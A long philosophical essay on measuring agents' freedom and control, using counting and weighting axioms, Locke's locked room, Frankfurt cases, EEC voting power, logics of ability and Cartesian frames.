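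Now suppose the second café starts serving water. STRICT MONOTONICITY puts {milk, water} above {milk}, and adding juice to both puts {milk, juice, water} above {milk, juice}. The café with three drinks therefore offers more freedom than the one with two. We can extend both arguments to sets of any finite size by swapping or adding one option at a time.

The first two axioms seem at least as plausible for control as for freedom. If only one outcome can happen whatever an agent does, the agent has no control over what happens, whichever outcome it is. INDEPENDENCE is harder to accept. Pattanaik and Xu thought the counting rule naive, and took their theorem as a reason to give up or weaken one of the axioms. In their example, {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom by INDIFFERENCE. By INDEPENDENCE, they remain equal when a red car is added to both, so {train, red car} offers no more freedom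 than {blue car, red car}. Yet someone who can choose only the colour of her car has less choice about how to travel than someone who can choose between a car and the train.

Ian Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, blames such puzzles on a failure to distinguish freedom from freedom of choice, since a person can gain one without gaining the other. Someone with a blue car who gets a red one gains the ability to drive a red car, but hardly any more choice about how to travel. One could add that the second car matters for control even if it takes her nowhere new, because it makes her more likely to get to work when the first one won't start.

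Pattanaik and Xu later proposed repairing the counting rule by putting similar options into groups and counting the groups. The two cars would then count once. Van Hees objects that similarity comes in degrees. A red bus has more in common with a blue train than red wine does, but if the rule treats all three as dissimilar, {blue train, red bus} offers as much freedom as {blue train, red wine}. Other economists have measured how far apart the most extreme options are. But by that measure, people who may express only far-left and far-right opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between.

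Van Hees himself tried to amend INDEPENDENCE so that a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the options already in the set. This sounds reasonable, but if "distance from a set" means distance from its nearest member, the amended axiom and INDIFFERENCE contradict each other. The contradiction already arises with four evenly spaced options, such as holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks:

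1. By INDIFFERENCE, {1} and {4} offer the same freedom.
2. Add the three-week holiday to both. It is further from 1 than from 4, so {1, 3} offers more than {3, 4}.
3. Add the two-week holiday. It is one week from its nearest neighbour in each set, so {1, 2, 3} offers more than {2, 3, 4}.
4. Now start again from {1} and {4}, but add the two-week holiday first. It is further from 4 than from 1, so {2, 4} offers more than {1, 2}.
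5. Add the three-week holiday. It is one week from its nearest neighbour in each set, so {2, 3, 4} offers more than {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts step 3.

Measuring the distance to the furthest member instead leads to a similar contradiction. Van Hees mentions other approaches to diversity that avoid these results, and he does not conclude that a measure of freedom can never account for variety. But his proofs show that a sensible-looking correction to counting can be inconsistent.

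### Weighing options

Counting also treats worthless options the same as valuable ones. Suppose a tyrant lets one subject choose among ten painful punishments and another choose between two good jobs. The first subject has more freedom if we count options. Amartya Sen objected that Pattanaik and Xu's whole approach neglects preferences, and that a person's freedom depends at least partly on what she prefers. The simplest version of this idea adds up the values of the options instead of counting them. The total value of the ten punishments might then be zero.

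Van Hees replies that preferences matter to how valuable a person's freedom is, but not to how much of it she has. Carter has defended a similar position for decades. In *A measure of freedom* (1999), he points out that liberals who want to increase or equalise freedom assume that people can have more or less of it. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), an interview with Costella, he argues that a measure based on the value of options captures what particular freedoms are good for but hides how extensive they are. On this view, a subject with ten punishments to choose from might have quite a lot of freedom that is of no use to him.

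If we weight options, we have to decide whose values to use. Using the agent's own preferences causes a problem. Huseynli notes that if freedom were the absence of burdensome desires, a prisoner could become free by wanting only what her guards allow. Similarly, if we weighted options by what the agent wants, locking the door would not reduce her control once she had stopped wanting to leave. The problem is worse when other people are at risk. An agent that can open a dam does not have less control over the valley because it has no interest in floods, and the people living below would want the weights to reflect what matters to them.

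Neither counting nor weighing options takes account of how reliably an agent follows through. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) quotes a passage in which Côté compares two people. Regina is resolute and very likely to do what she says she will, while Willy nearly always gives in to temptation. They have the same number of equally desirable options, so both methods rate them as equally free. Whether or not they are equally free, Willy has less control over how his life goes. Shepherd also holds that weak motivation reduces an agent's control.

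One simple way to combine these ideas is to multiply the success rate for each outcome by a weight and add up the results:

overall control = (w₁ × c₁) + (w₂ × c₂) + ... + (wₙ × cₙ)

Here c₁ is the agent's success rate for the first outcome and w₁ is that outcome's weight. Simply counting outcomes gives each a weight of 1. If Regina carries out each of her ten plans nine times in ten and Willy carries out each of his ten half the time, her total is 9 and his is 5. But the formula still treats outcomes separately, so it cannot represent the fact that the runner can either run a fast first lap or finish the race, but not both.

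### Actions that go together

Carter describes overall freedom as an aggregate of specific freedoms, but he does not favour a simple count of them. He told Costella that he prefers to aggregate over "expected sets of conjunctively unprevented options". Options are *conjunctively unprevented* when nobody would stop the agent from taking all of them together.

Suppose a bookshop has ten different books at £10 each. A customer with £10 can buy any one of them, and so can a customer with £100, so each has ten single freedoms. But the customer with £10 can leave the shop in only 11 ways, with no books or with one of the ten. The other can leave with any combination of the books, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways.

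The word "expected" means that the total takes probability into account. If a guard has a one in four chance of stopping the richer customer from leaving with more than one book, each combination of two or more books counts as 0.75 instead of 1. The total is 11 + (0.75 × 1,013), or about 771.

Threats work by removing combinations of options. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he will set fire to her car if she goes to a meeting. She can still go to the meeting, and she can still keep her car safe, but she can no longer do both. The man has gained a good deal of control over her, even though a list of her single freedoms is the same as before.

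The same mistake can make an agent seem to have more control than it has. Suppose one button both lights a lamp and opens a dam, which floods a valley. The agent can light the lamp, leave it dark, flood the valley or keep it dry. If we added up these single outcomes, we would credit it with as much control as an agent with separate buttons for the lamp and the dam. But it cannot light the lamp and keep the valley dry. It can produce only two combinations of lamp and dam, while an agent with two buttons can produce four. Measures of control in bits are also based on the combined outcomes an agent can produce, not on a list of separate effects.

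### The lamp and the dam

Suppose two agents are exact duplicates, but one has a button that controls the lamp and the other has a button that controls the dam. They have equal control if we count outcomes, but not if we weigh them. If the lamp allows one person to read, 5,000 people live in the valley, and we weigh outcomes by the number of people they affect, the agent at the dam has 5,000 times as much control.

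Carter's measure would not make them equal either, even though it doesn't weigh options by their value. He gives an action more weight the more space and time its foreseeable results take up, and a flood takes up far more than the light of a lamp. Matthew Kramer, another theorist of freedom, takes a middle course by adjusting the physical extent of the available actions according to how valuable they are.

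Different rules can even rank the two agents in opposite orders. If we give the agent with the lamp twelve buttons and twelve lamps, it can produce 4,096 combinations of light and dark, while the agent at the dam still has two options. The agent with the lamps then has far more control if we count combinations, but far less if we count the people affected.

A ranking is not enough for COMPARABILITY either. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms imply that three options offer more freedom than two, but not how much more. Carter remarks that welfare economists are often content with weaker comparisons of this kind, whereas a principle such as equal freedom requires actual amounts. COMPARABILITY also requires them, because it is the claim that amounts of control never differ by much. The customers in the bookshop have 11 and 1,024 combinations, so one has about 93 times as many as the other. On a base-2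 logarithmic scale, the figures are about 3.5 and 10, and the ratio is about three. Both scales rank the customers in the same order, but they differ greatly on the size of the gap.

Some comparisons do not depend on these choices. On any rule that gives the lamp positive weight, however we scale the amounts, the agent with the working lamp has more control than its duplicate at the dead button, so EQUALITY fails. COMPARABILITY cannot be settled as simply, because the agents at the lamp and the dam have equal control by one rule and differ by a factor of thousands by another.

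The economist Robert Sugden argues that freedom cannot be measured because there is no value-neutral way to measure action. Carter replies that a measure can leave values out of its definition even if people choose it for ethical reasons. This seems right, and it also applies to control. An engineer designing a control panel has reason to count the settings it allows, while a safety inspector has reason to weigh them by the lives at risk. Their different purposes don't make either rule mistaken. The statement that two agents have comparable control is neither true nor false until someone chooses a rule for adding up outcomes, a scale, and a limit on what counts as a small difference.

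## Thought experiments with equal abilities and unequal control

The most useful cases for testing EQUALITY are pairs in which one agent can bring about everything the other can, and something more. People who disagree about how to add up outcomes may still agree about such pairs, for example that someone who is locked in has lost control. Philosophers have described several of these pairs, mostly while arguing about free will, and the voting rules of the European Economic Community provided a real example. Other cases look similar but test a different claim.

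### The locked room

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI), John Locke describes a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with somebody he longs to see. When he wakes, he is delighted with the company and stays. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man stays voluntarily, yet he is not free to leave, because freedom, for Locke, is the power to do something or not to do it, whichever one prefers. The man stays, as he prefers, but he would still be there if he preferred to leave.

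Modern retellings often add that the man doesn't know about the lock. Locke says only that he was asleep when he was brought in, but the addition is useful for testing EQUALITY. Suppose the man has an exact duplicate in a room that is identical except that its door is unlocked. As long as neither has tried the door, the two can have the same beliefs as well as the same bodies. If one had tried it and found it locked, their beliefs would differ.

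His ignorance of the lock also avoids a puzzle about whether he stays willingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* reports a worry that a paralysed person who knows he can't move cannot willingly refrain from moving. A man who knew about the lock might likewise be unable to stay willingly. The lock would have kept him there anyway, but his choice may still have helped cause him to stay, because an event can have two causes that are each sufficient for it.

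The two men are internally identical, and only the lock differs. Each has a success rate of 1 if he intends to stay. If they intend to leave, the man with the unlocked door has a success rate of 1 and the other has a success rate of 0. Anyone who looked only at the goals the men actually have would miss this difference.

A defender of EQUALITY could reply that the locked man gains control over something else, because the lock also keeps other people out. If an unwelcome visitor would otherwise have joined the conversation, the locked man has lost control over leaving but gained some over how he spends his evening. This is a fair point about real locks, but we can stipulate that nobody else would have come. Then his twin can do everything he can, and can also leave, so the twin has more overall control on any rule that gives leaving some weight.

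Another reply is that the locked man is still able to leave. Kittle's *Free will and the ability to do otherwise* (2015) has a similar example in which someone quietly locks Olivia in her office. She keeps the general ability to leave, which a severely paralysed person would lack, but loses the specific ability. This helps the case against EQUALITY, because Olivia and a colleague in an unlocked office share the general ability but differ in whether they can get home.

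### The intervener who never intervenes

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a subtler kind of obstacle. In Kittle's version, Jones is thinking about killing Smith. Black also wants Smith dead but would prefer not to do the killing himself, so he puts a device in Jones's brain that would make Jones commit the murder if he showed any sign of deciding against it. Jones shows no such sign and kills Smith on his own.

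Jones thinks and acts exactly as he would have done without Black. Black's presence changes only what would have happened if Jones had wavered. The usual verdict is that Jones is morally responsible for the killing although he could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt concluded that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise.

The device complicates a test of EQUALITY because a man with a device in his brain is not a duplicate of a man without one. We could treat the device as part of Black's equipment, or let Black watch Jones with a scanner from across the street. Neither option settles the harder question of whether Black's presence changes Jones's abilities.

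Neil Levy claims in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* that we have no principled reason to ignore interveners who would disable an agent while taking account of those who would enable one. Cova and Naar's *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?* discusses his main example, in which Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well, but she has a pathological fear of deep water and would panic if she attempted a rescue. Without her knowledge, a kindly neurosurgeon has implanted a chip that would dampen her fear if she decided to go in. She decides not to, and the child drowns.

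Levy thinks Jillian is responsible for failing to save the child because, with the surgeon there, she could have done it. Without the surgeon, she could not have saved the child and would not have been responsible. So the surgeon gave her a capacity without doing anything. By the same reasoning, Black may have taken capacities away from Jones, including some that responsibility depends on. Levy suspects that people resist this conclusion because they assume the mind is confined to the skull.

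Cova had already suggested a simple way to avoid the problem in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*. He argued that we can judge directly that Jones is responsible, without comparing him to a Jones in a case without Black. Levy replied that this direct judgement may rest on the same assumption about the skull.

Cova and Naar therefore try to show that our verdicts about Jones and Jillian do not conflict. Levy asks whether Jillian is responsible for *failing to do* something, whereas Frankfurt's cases concern responsibility for *doing* something. To make the questions match, Cova and Naar imagine Jillian without her phobia. She is responsible for failing to save the child if she decides not to help and nothing stands in her way, but not if an intervener would have stopped her from deciding to help, because then she could not have saved the child. One might still blame her for her indifference.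 So interveners can remove capacities as well as add them, and either change affects what an agent can be responsible for failing to do.

They then explain why some capacities are less sensitive to interveners than others. They use *power* to mean a real property that a thing has regardless of what would happen to it in a particular situation. A *Humean disposition* is only a fact about how the thing would behave in that situation. A fragile glass in thick wrapping has the power to break when struck, but not the Humean disposition. A sturdy cup would have the Humean disposition without the power if a sorcerer stood ready to shatter it at the first blow.

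Interveners change what would happen, so they change Humean dispositions, but they usually don't change powers. According to Cova and Naar, the capacity to respond to reasons is a power, and Jillian has it even without the surgeon. If she walked on along the beach, attacked an old lady and stole her purse, nobody would accept her fear of deep water as an excuse. The surgeon gives her only a Humean disposition to save this child.

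The distinction isn't always clear. Cova and Naar imagine Mary, who cannot swim. If her fairy godmother gives her a potion that would make her a champion swimmer for an hour, and she never drinks it, she has not gained the power to swim. But if the gift is a necklace that would make her swim well whenever she chose to, and she wears it everywhere for years, they are inclined to say that she does have the power, even if she hates water and never goes in. So a lasting part of someone's surroundings may contribute to her powers, though a duplicate of Mary without the necklace would still share everything that depends on her body alone.

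This reply to Levy further weakens the case for EQUALITY. An agent's powers are roughly what it shares with its duplicates, while its control depends on what would happen if it tried, and therefore on its Humean dispositions. If interveners can change those dispositions without changing the agent's powers, they can change its control without changing its abilities.

Kadri Vihvelin says that the agent in a Frankfurt case keeps the ability to do otherwise, in the sense that matters for responsibility. Cohen (2016) objects in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases* that her view conflicts with parallel cases in which an idle intervener gives an agent an ability. If Vihvelin is right, Jones keeps his abilities but has less control, as a counterexample to EQUALITY requires. If she is wrong, Frankfurt's case may not be a fair test, because Black would take over Jones's decision, and deciding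 is about as basic as anything a person does.

A small change to the story avoids the dispute over whether Black could interfere with Jones's mind. Suppose Black has no device and is waiting in the next room to shoot Smith himself if Jones does not. Jones can pull the trigger or put the gun down, just as he could if Black were abroad. But Jones no longer controls whether Smith survives, because Smith dies whatever Jones does.

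### Paralysis and locked-in syndrome

Dung contrasts two medical conditions to explain what he calls *efficacy*, the extent to which an agent's goal-directed behaviour affects the world without somebody else's help. He denies that paraplegia diminishes a person's agency in this respect, since people with paraplegia can affect the world directly in many ways. People with locked-in syndrome cannot move, except to communicate with their eyes. Dung says their agency is diminished because they lack efficacy, although they can have goals, plan ahead and act for reasons as well as anyone.

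The two people in this contrast differ in body but not in mind. They could be in the same hospital room with the same staff, so the difference in control need not come from their environments. Raising an arm is a basic ability that only the person with paraplegia has, so their basic abilities differ. The case is therefore not a counterexample to EQUALITY, though it does refute the claim that *mental* abilities fix control. Counting only acts of will as basic would give the two patients the same basic abilities, but it has the same drawback as it had with Schwarz's robots.

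Locke passes over the same distinction when he says that palsy and the stocks both stop a man's legs from obeying his mind. Palsy changes the man's body, while the stocks leave him with the same general ability to walk as a duplicate of him standing outside them. The omission doesn't affect Locke's argument, because he only wants examples of people who aren't free to walk away.

Dung's verdict about locked-in syndrome can also be challenged if we apply it to control instead of efficacy. On his scale, a system lacks even minimal efficacy if a human has to carry out everything it does. A patient whose nurse watches her eyes and opens the window whenever she asks would score very low. Yet as long as the nurse is reliable, the patient controls whether the window is open, just as a general can control an army while giving all his orders from a desk.

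In one thought experiment, two patients are exact duplicates and can move only their eyes. One has a screen that follows her gaze, and she uses it to write to her family, turn on the lights and pay her bills. The other is in a hospital where nobody has noticed that she is conscious. She makes the same eye movements, but the staff take them for reflexes, so she can't get anyone to close the curtains. The patients have the same basic abilities, but the first has much more control over her environment.

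### A game car and a delivery van

Dung's discussion of artificial systems suggests another case. A program sends signals that mean left, right, faster and slower. In one world the signals steer a car in a video game, and in another they steer a real delivery van. The program and its signals are the same, and only what they are connected to differs. Dung says the AI in a video game has low efficacy because it affects only a virtual environment, while a system that acts successfully on the physical world without human help has high efficacy.

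A realist about virtual worlds may disagree. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, holds that virtual objects are real objects made of data, not illusions. A realist could argue that the game car is real and the program really steers it, so the program has as much control as it would have over the van.

The realist has a good case if we count outcomes. Suppose the game copies every street in the town where the van makes its deliveries. Then every route the van can take has a matching route for the game car. The program might even reach addresses more reliably in the game, where tyres don't wear and cameras don't get muddy.

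But if we weigh outcomes by what depends on them, control of the van usually counts for more, because a mistake could kill a cyclist. The realist can accept this, since virtual things can be real without all mattering as much as cyclists do. The physical world does not always matter more, though. A program that could wipe out a virtual town on which thousands of players had spent years would control something more important than one driving a van around an empty field.

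This pair is like the lamp and the dam. Neither program can do everything the other can and more, and which has more control depends on the rule for adding up outcomes. A clearer test would disconnect the program from the game but let it keep sending signals. The program would then lose its control over the car, whether or not the car was real.

### Luxembourg's vote

The Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community is a real example. From 1958 to 1972 it had six members, and for many decisions their votes had different weights. According to Felsenthal and Machover's *A Priori Voting Power* (2003), Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, and a proposal needed at least 12 of the 17 votes.

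Luxembourg's vote could never change the result under this rule. Its one vote would have mattered only if the other five members had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, one short of the 12 needed. But each of them had two or four votes, so their total was always even.

Writers on *voting power* measure the influence that a voter has because of the decision rule alone. The standard measure is due to Lionel Penrose, who published it in 1946:

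voting power = (combinations of the other members' votes in which this member decides the result) ÷ (all combinations of the other members' votes)

The five other members could vote yes or no in 2⁵, or 32, ways. Belgium's vote decided the result in six of these, so its voting power was 6/32, or about 0.19, while Luxembourg's was zero.

Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side in half of all possible votes. Felsenthal and Machover call this luck rather than influence, much as Shepherd distinguishes the hopeless batter's home run from control. Penrose's measure removes the luck by giving a score of 0 to a voter that is on the winning side half the time and a score of 1 to a voter that always decides the result.

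In 1973 Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined and the Council changed its weights. Germany, France, Italy and Britain had ten votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands five, Denmark and Ireland three, and Luxembourg two. The quota was 41 out of 58. Luxembourg's share of the votes had fallen from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, but its vote could now matter. It decided the result whenever the others cast 39 or 40 votes in favour. They could not reach 39, but they could reach 40 in five ways:

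- The four largest members vote yes and all the other members vote no. This can happen in one way.
- Three of the four largest vote yes together with Belgium and the Netherlands, and the others vote no. This can happen in four ways, depending on which large member is missing.

The eight other members could vote in 256 ways, so Luxembourg's voting power was 5/256, or about 0.02. When Greece joined in 1981, Luxembourg kept its two votes and its voting power rose again:

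| Rules from | Luxembourg's votes | Share of all votes | Quota | Combinations in which it decides | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1 of 17 | 5.9% | 12 | 0 of 32 | 0 |
| 1973 | 2 of 58 | 3.4% | 41 | 5 of 256 | 0.0195 |
| 1981 | 2 of 63 | 3.2% | 45 | 26 of 512 | 0.0508 |

Felsenthal and Machover attribute these gains mostly to blunders in allocating the weights. In 1981 Luxembourg even had as much voting power as Denmark and Ireland, which had three votes each.

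In all three periods Luxembourg's minister could vote yes or no, but the effect of that vote under the rules varied. A treaty set the voting weights, so Luxembourg's second vote in 1973 was not an increase in the minister's ability. Even if it is counted as one, the change in 1981 happened without any change in Luxembourg's votes.

Penrose's measure treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, and critics object that real governments don't vote at random. This objection doesn't affect the result for 1958, because no combination gave Luxembourg the deciding vote, so its influence was zero however likely each combination was. The figures for 1973 and 1981 do depend on the assumption, but Luxembourg had some influence in those years as long as at least one combination that gave it the deciding vote could have occurred.

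A *relative* measure would have been less useful here. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of three voters with one vote each. Each voter decides the result in one of the four combinations of the others' votes if proposals need unanimous support, and in two if a simple majority is enough. Every voter has a third of the total voting power under both rules, so the shares don't show that majority rule gives each of them twice as much influence.

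The best reply to the textbook story comes from *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018). Luxembourg was powerless only in weighted votes on proposals from the European Commission. Other weighted decisions needed 12 votes and the support of at least four of the six states. If Germany, France and Italy voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no, there were 12 votes but only three states in favour, so Luxembourg had the deciding vote. This was one of the 32 possible combinations of the other five states' votes, and the only one in which Luxembourg's vote was decisive.

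This corrects the history but does not support EQUALITY. With the same single vote in the same year, the same minister could sometimes decide the result under one rule but never under the other. This comparison isolates the effect of the rule better than the one between 1958 and 1973, because the member states and their weights stay the same.

Luxembourg also had sources of influence other than its voting weight. Every state had a veto during a transition period that lasted until the end of 1965. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had settled their position by majority vote among themselves and then cast their five votes together, Luxembourg's voting power would have been about 0.19, the same as Belgium's. In 1966 its prime minister, Pierre Werner, helped broker the compromise that ended a French boycott of the Council. These examples fit Felsenthal and Machover's view that the power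 that comes from the rules is only one component of a state's actual power.

### The twin argument

These cases are all attempts to find two agents, or twins, that fit the following argument:

1. The twins have the same basic abilities.
2. The twins differ in overall control.
3. If overall control supervened on basic abilities, agents with the same basic abilities could not differ in overall control.
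4. So overall control does not supervene on basic abilities.

The third premise follows from the definition of supervenience, so the argument requires only that the twins be possible. The laws of nature clearly allow locks, though a sceptic might doubt that they allow a device like Black's.

The first premise is true only in some cases. It is false of the patients in Dung's original contrast and doubtful in Frankfurt's, but it holds for the men in the two rooms, the two patients who can move only their eyes, and Jones with Black in the next room or abroad. Casting a vote is not a basic ability, because a raised hand counts as a vote only under certain rules, but the minister can raise his hand whatever the rules are. McKitrick thinks that a key's power to open a door is extrinsic. Someone who thinks the same of some abilities can still accept that twins share the abilities that do not depend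 on their surroundings.

The second premise needs more care, because a difference in control over one outcome may not amount to a difference in overall control. In the 1960s, for example, the two voting rules applied at the same time to different kinds of decision, so Luxembourg's overall control included what it could do under both. To get twins, we have to imagine two Councils that are alike except that one always requires the support of four states. In that Council, Luxembourg could do everything it could do in the other and could also decide some votes. The locked room case works the same way if we stipulate that nobody else would have come in. The case of the game car and the van doesn't, because each program controls something the other doesn't.

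So the argument succeeds for some pairs, and EQUALITY is false. But COMPARABILITY allows small differences between twins, and several of these cases show only a small difference. A man who cannot leave a room for one evening has not lost much of his overall control. Luxembourg's voting power rose by less than two percentage points in 1973, from zero to 0.0195. The ratio between the two figures would be a poor guide to how much had changed, because it would make any increase from zero infinite.

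The two patients who can move only their eyes differ much more in their control. One writes letters, manages her money and decides who visits her, while the other can do none of this. The first has far more control whether we count the outcomes she can settle or weigh them by how much they matter to her, so the two rules give the same ranking here, unlike in the case of the lamps and the dam. A defender of COMPARABILITY could still choose a scale that compresses the gap, or say that two agents' control differs "by much" only when the gap is larger than this one. But the defender would then have to call the patients' control roughly similar, and neither patient would have any reason to agree.

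## How basic abilities combine into larger ones

A list of what the two patients can do directly would not show that only one of them can write letters. Even for one agent in one place, such a list leaves out much, because abilities do not simply add together.

### A red card on request

A woman draws a card from a shuffled, face-down pack. Every card is red or black, so she is able to draw a card that is red or black. But she can't make sure that she draws a red card, and she can't make sure that she draws a black one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this example from Anthony Kenny, who used it in 1975 to argue against the view that ability is a kind of possibility.

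On the simplest version of that view, a person is able to do something if she does it in at least one of the relevant possible situations. Suppose that in one of these situations the woman draws a card that is red or black. If the card is red, the view implies that she is able to draw a red card, and if it is black, that she is able to draw a black one. Either way, she would have an ability that she seems to lack. A weaker logic of possibility would not avoid this result, because the step from "possibly red or black" to "possibly red or possibly black" is valid even in the weakest standard system.

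Mark Brown replied to Kenny by using sets of situations instead of single ones. Each action open to the woman has a set of possible results, and she is able to do something if she does it in every possible result of at least one action. If she takes the top card, it may be the ace of spades or the two of hearts. Whichever card she takes, it is red or black in every possible result, but not red in every one, so she is able to take a card that is red or black but not able to take a red one. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and success*, gives a formula for this view and attributes equivalent views to John Horty and Nuel Belnap.

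Loets, in *Inexact Ability*, defends a more conservative solution. Her version of the case is a darts novice who can hit the board but, it seems, can hit neither the top nor the bottom of it. She suggests that "able to" often means "able to intentionally". In the sense that doesn't require intention, the novice is able to hit the top or able to hit the bottom, since a dart that hits the board hits one of them, but he can't do either intentionally. Loets also argues that Brown's kind of theory is too strict for ordinary speech. Football fans say that Messi is able to score a particular penalty, even though the goalkeeper could save any kick he might take.

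This dispute about the word "able" matters less for control, which means bringing things about as one intends. Both sides can agree that the woman doesn't control the colour of her card. She draws red half the time when she tries for red, but she would draw it just as often if she were trying for black. In Loets's more extreme example, Ann buys a lottery ticket hoping to lose. She will almost certainly lose, yet it sounds odd to say that she is able to lose the lottery. A high success rate is poor evidence of control if the agent would have got the same result whatever she intended.

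### Doing both

Kenny's example shows that an agent may be able to do one thing or another without being able to do either in particular. An agent may also be able to do each of two things but not both together, as with the runner who could not run a fast first lap and still finish the race. This can happen even with simple movements. A man standing on the floor can hold up his left foot, and he can hold up his right foot, but he can't hold up both at once.

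Whether two abilities combine may depend on the environment. A person standing on Earth can lift either foot, but he can't hold both up at once. On a space station he could, with the same muscles, because he wouldn't need a foot on the floor to support him. In other cases the obstacle is in the agent. Nobody can breathe in and out at the same time, on Earth or in orbit.

Two abilities fail to combine when the agent needs a different choice to exercise each one. For example, an agent may be able to lift his left foot by making one choice and his right foot by making another, but to lift both he would need a single choice that achieves both results.

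### Ensuring and replying

Brown's condition is a version of what game theorists would call a guarantee. Let S be a set of outcomes an agent might aim for, and let a · e be the outcome when the agent makes choice a and the environment makes move e. A "move" here is any way things outside the agent may be or turn out, such as the order of a shuffled pack.

- The agent can *ensure* S if there is some choice a such that, for every environment move e, a · e is in S.
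- The agent *has a reply* to every move if, for every environment move e, there is some choice a such that a · e is in S.

The two definitions differ only in the order of "there is some" and "for every". An agent that can ensure S has one choice that works against every move, while an agent that only has a reply to every move may need a different choice for each.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player has a winning reply to every throw, but no throw wins against all three, so she cannot ensure a win. Kenny's case has the same structure. However the pack is ordered, 26 of the 52 positions hold a red card, so some choice would always produce one. But no position holds a red card in every possible order, so the person choosing cannot ensure that she gets one.

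An agent that can ensure an outcome has a reply to every move the environment might make, because the same choice works against all of them. An agent that has a reply to every move can ensure the outcome only if it learns the environment's move before it chooses. It can then follow a *policy*, a rule that assigns a choice to each thing it might learn. If someone turns the pack face up, the woman can ensure that she draws a red card by following the policy of taking one she can see.

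Ensuring is a strict standard because it ignores probabilities. A woman who draws a card face down from a pack of 51 red cards and one black one has a 98 per cent chance of drawing red, but she cannot ensure it. She also cannot ensure it if the pack has one red card and 51 black ones, which gives her about a 2 per cent chance. Ensuring is therefore better suited to studying how abilities combine than to measuring degrees of control.

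### One button and two kinds of wiring

In the world where the button is wired straight to the lamp, pressing lights the lamp and not pressing leaves it dark. Suppose that in another world the lamp also depends on a switch in the cellar, much as a lamp on a staircase may depend on switches at the top and the bottom. The agent can neither see the cellar switch nor move it, and the switch may be in either position:

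| | Cellar switch left | Cellar switch right |
|---|---|---|
| Press | pressed, lit | pressed, dark |
| Leave | unpressed, dark | unpressed, lit |

The agent still determines whether the button goes down, but it can no longer ensure that the lamp is lit or ensure that it is dark, because each row contains both results. However, for each position of the switch, the agent has a choice that produces whichever result it wants.

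Now suppose an indicator next to the button shows the position of the cellar switch. The agent still has two actions, but it has four policies. It can always press, never press, press only when the switch is set to the left, or press only when it is set to the right. The third policy always lights the lamp and the fourth always leaves it dark.

| Can the agent ensure this outcome? | Direct wiring | Hidden switch | Hidden switch with indicator |
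|---|---|---|---|
| Button pressed | yes | yes | yes |
| Button unpressed | yes | yes | yes |
| Lamp lit | yes | no | yes |
| Lamp dark | yes | no | yes |
| Button pressed and lamp lit | yes | no | no |
| Button unpressed and lamp dark | yes | no | no |
| Button pressed and lamp dark | no | no | no |
| Button unpressed and lamp lit | no | no | no |

The indicator restores the agent's control over the lamp but not everything the direct wiring allowed. With the indicator, the agent can ensure that the button is pressed and can ensure that the lamp is lit, but cannot ensure both at once, because pressing the button puts the lamp out if the switch is on the right. This would matter if, say, the button also rang a bell that the agent wanted to ring.

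### Cartesian frames

The table with the cellar switch uses a notation that *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) develops for describing what agents can do. A *Cartesian frame* has three parts: a set A of options for the agent (the table's rows), a set E of options for the environment (the columns), and a function that takes one of each and gives the possible world that results (the cells). The name refers to Descartes, because a frame treats the agent as separate from its environment and free to choose any row.

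Their main example is a driver with a choice of roads. The numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The seaside road has a fine view in sunshine, but it makes her late when it rains. The highway always gets her there on time, and by taking it she can ensure at least a 5. She then discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather. This adds a row of three 6s, so she can now ensure at least a 6, although she drives no better than before.

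A weather forecast would help her in a different way. With all three roads to choose from, she could take the seaside road on sunny days and the country road otherwise. She would then get a 7 on sunny days, but her guaranteed minimum would still be 6, so a list of guaranteed minimums would not show this gain.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows that contain the same worlds as one act and delete the duplicate. They also delete duplicate columns. With the dead button, the rows for pressing and not pressing are identical if the worlds in the frame record only whether the lamp is lit, so the agent has one option. If the worlds also record the button's position, the agent has two. The number of options therefore depends partly on how finely we describe the outcomes. In the paper's example of differing descriptions, one set of worlds records what Amy has for lunch, and a finer set also records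 the colour of her socks.

Frames also make it possible to compare two agents without weighing outcomes. A *morphism* from one frame to another matches each option of the first agent with an option of the second, and each state of the second environment with a state of the first. The matching must preserve results. If it takes option a to g(a) and state f to h(f), then

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

where · and ⋆ give the results in the first and second frames. It follows that the second agent can ensure everything the first can. If a ensures S in the first frame, a · h(f) is in S for every f. Then g(a) ⋆ f is also in S for every f, so g(a) ensures S in the second frame.

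Locke's prisoner and his twin in the unlocked room fit this pattern. The prisoner ends up inside whether he stays or tries to leave, while his twin ends up inside if he stays and outside if he leaves. We can match both of the prisoner's options with the twin's option of staying, so there is a morphism from the prisoner's frame to the twin's. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the prisoner has no option that ends with him outside. There is no morphism either way between the agents at the lamp and the dam, so we cannot rank them by their frames alone.

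We can also draw the line between agent and environment in different places. Suppose two bank managers each hold a key to a vault that opens only if they turn both keys at the same moment. If we treat one manager as the agent, her colleague is part of her environment, and she can ensure that the vault stays shut but not that it opens. If we treat the two as one agent, they can ensure either. The managers have gained no new basic ability, but they have to coordinate, and we assume they can when we use a frame for the pair.

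### Opening a safe

So far each agent has made one choice. When agents act many times, what they learn between attempts may matter much more than what they can do in each one. Herbert Simon, who studied problem solving in people and computers, illustrated this in 1962 with a ten-dial safe. A smaller version has three dials, each with 100 numbers.

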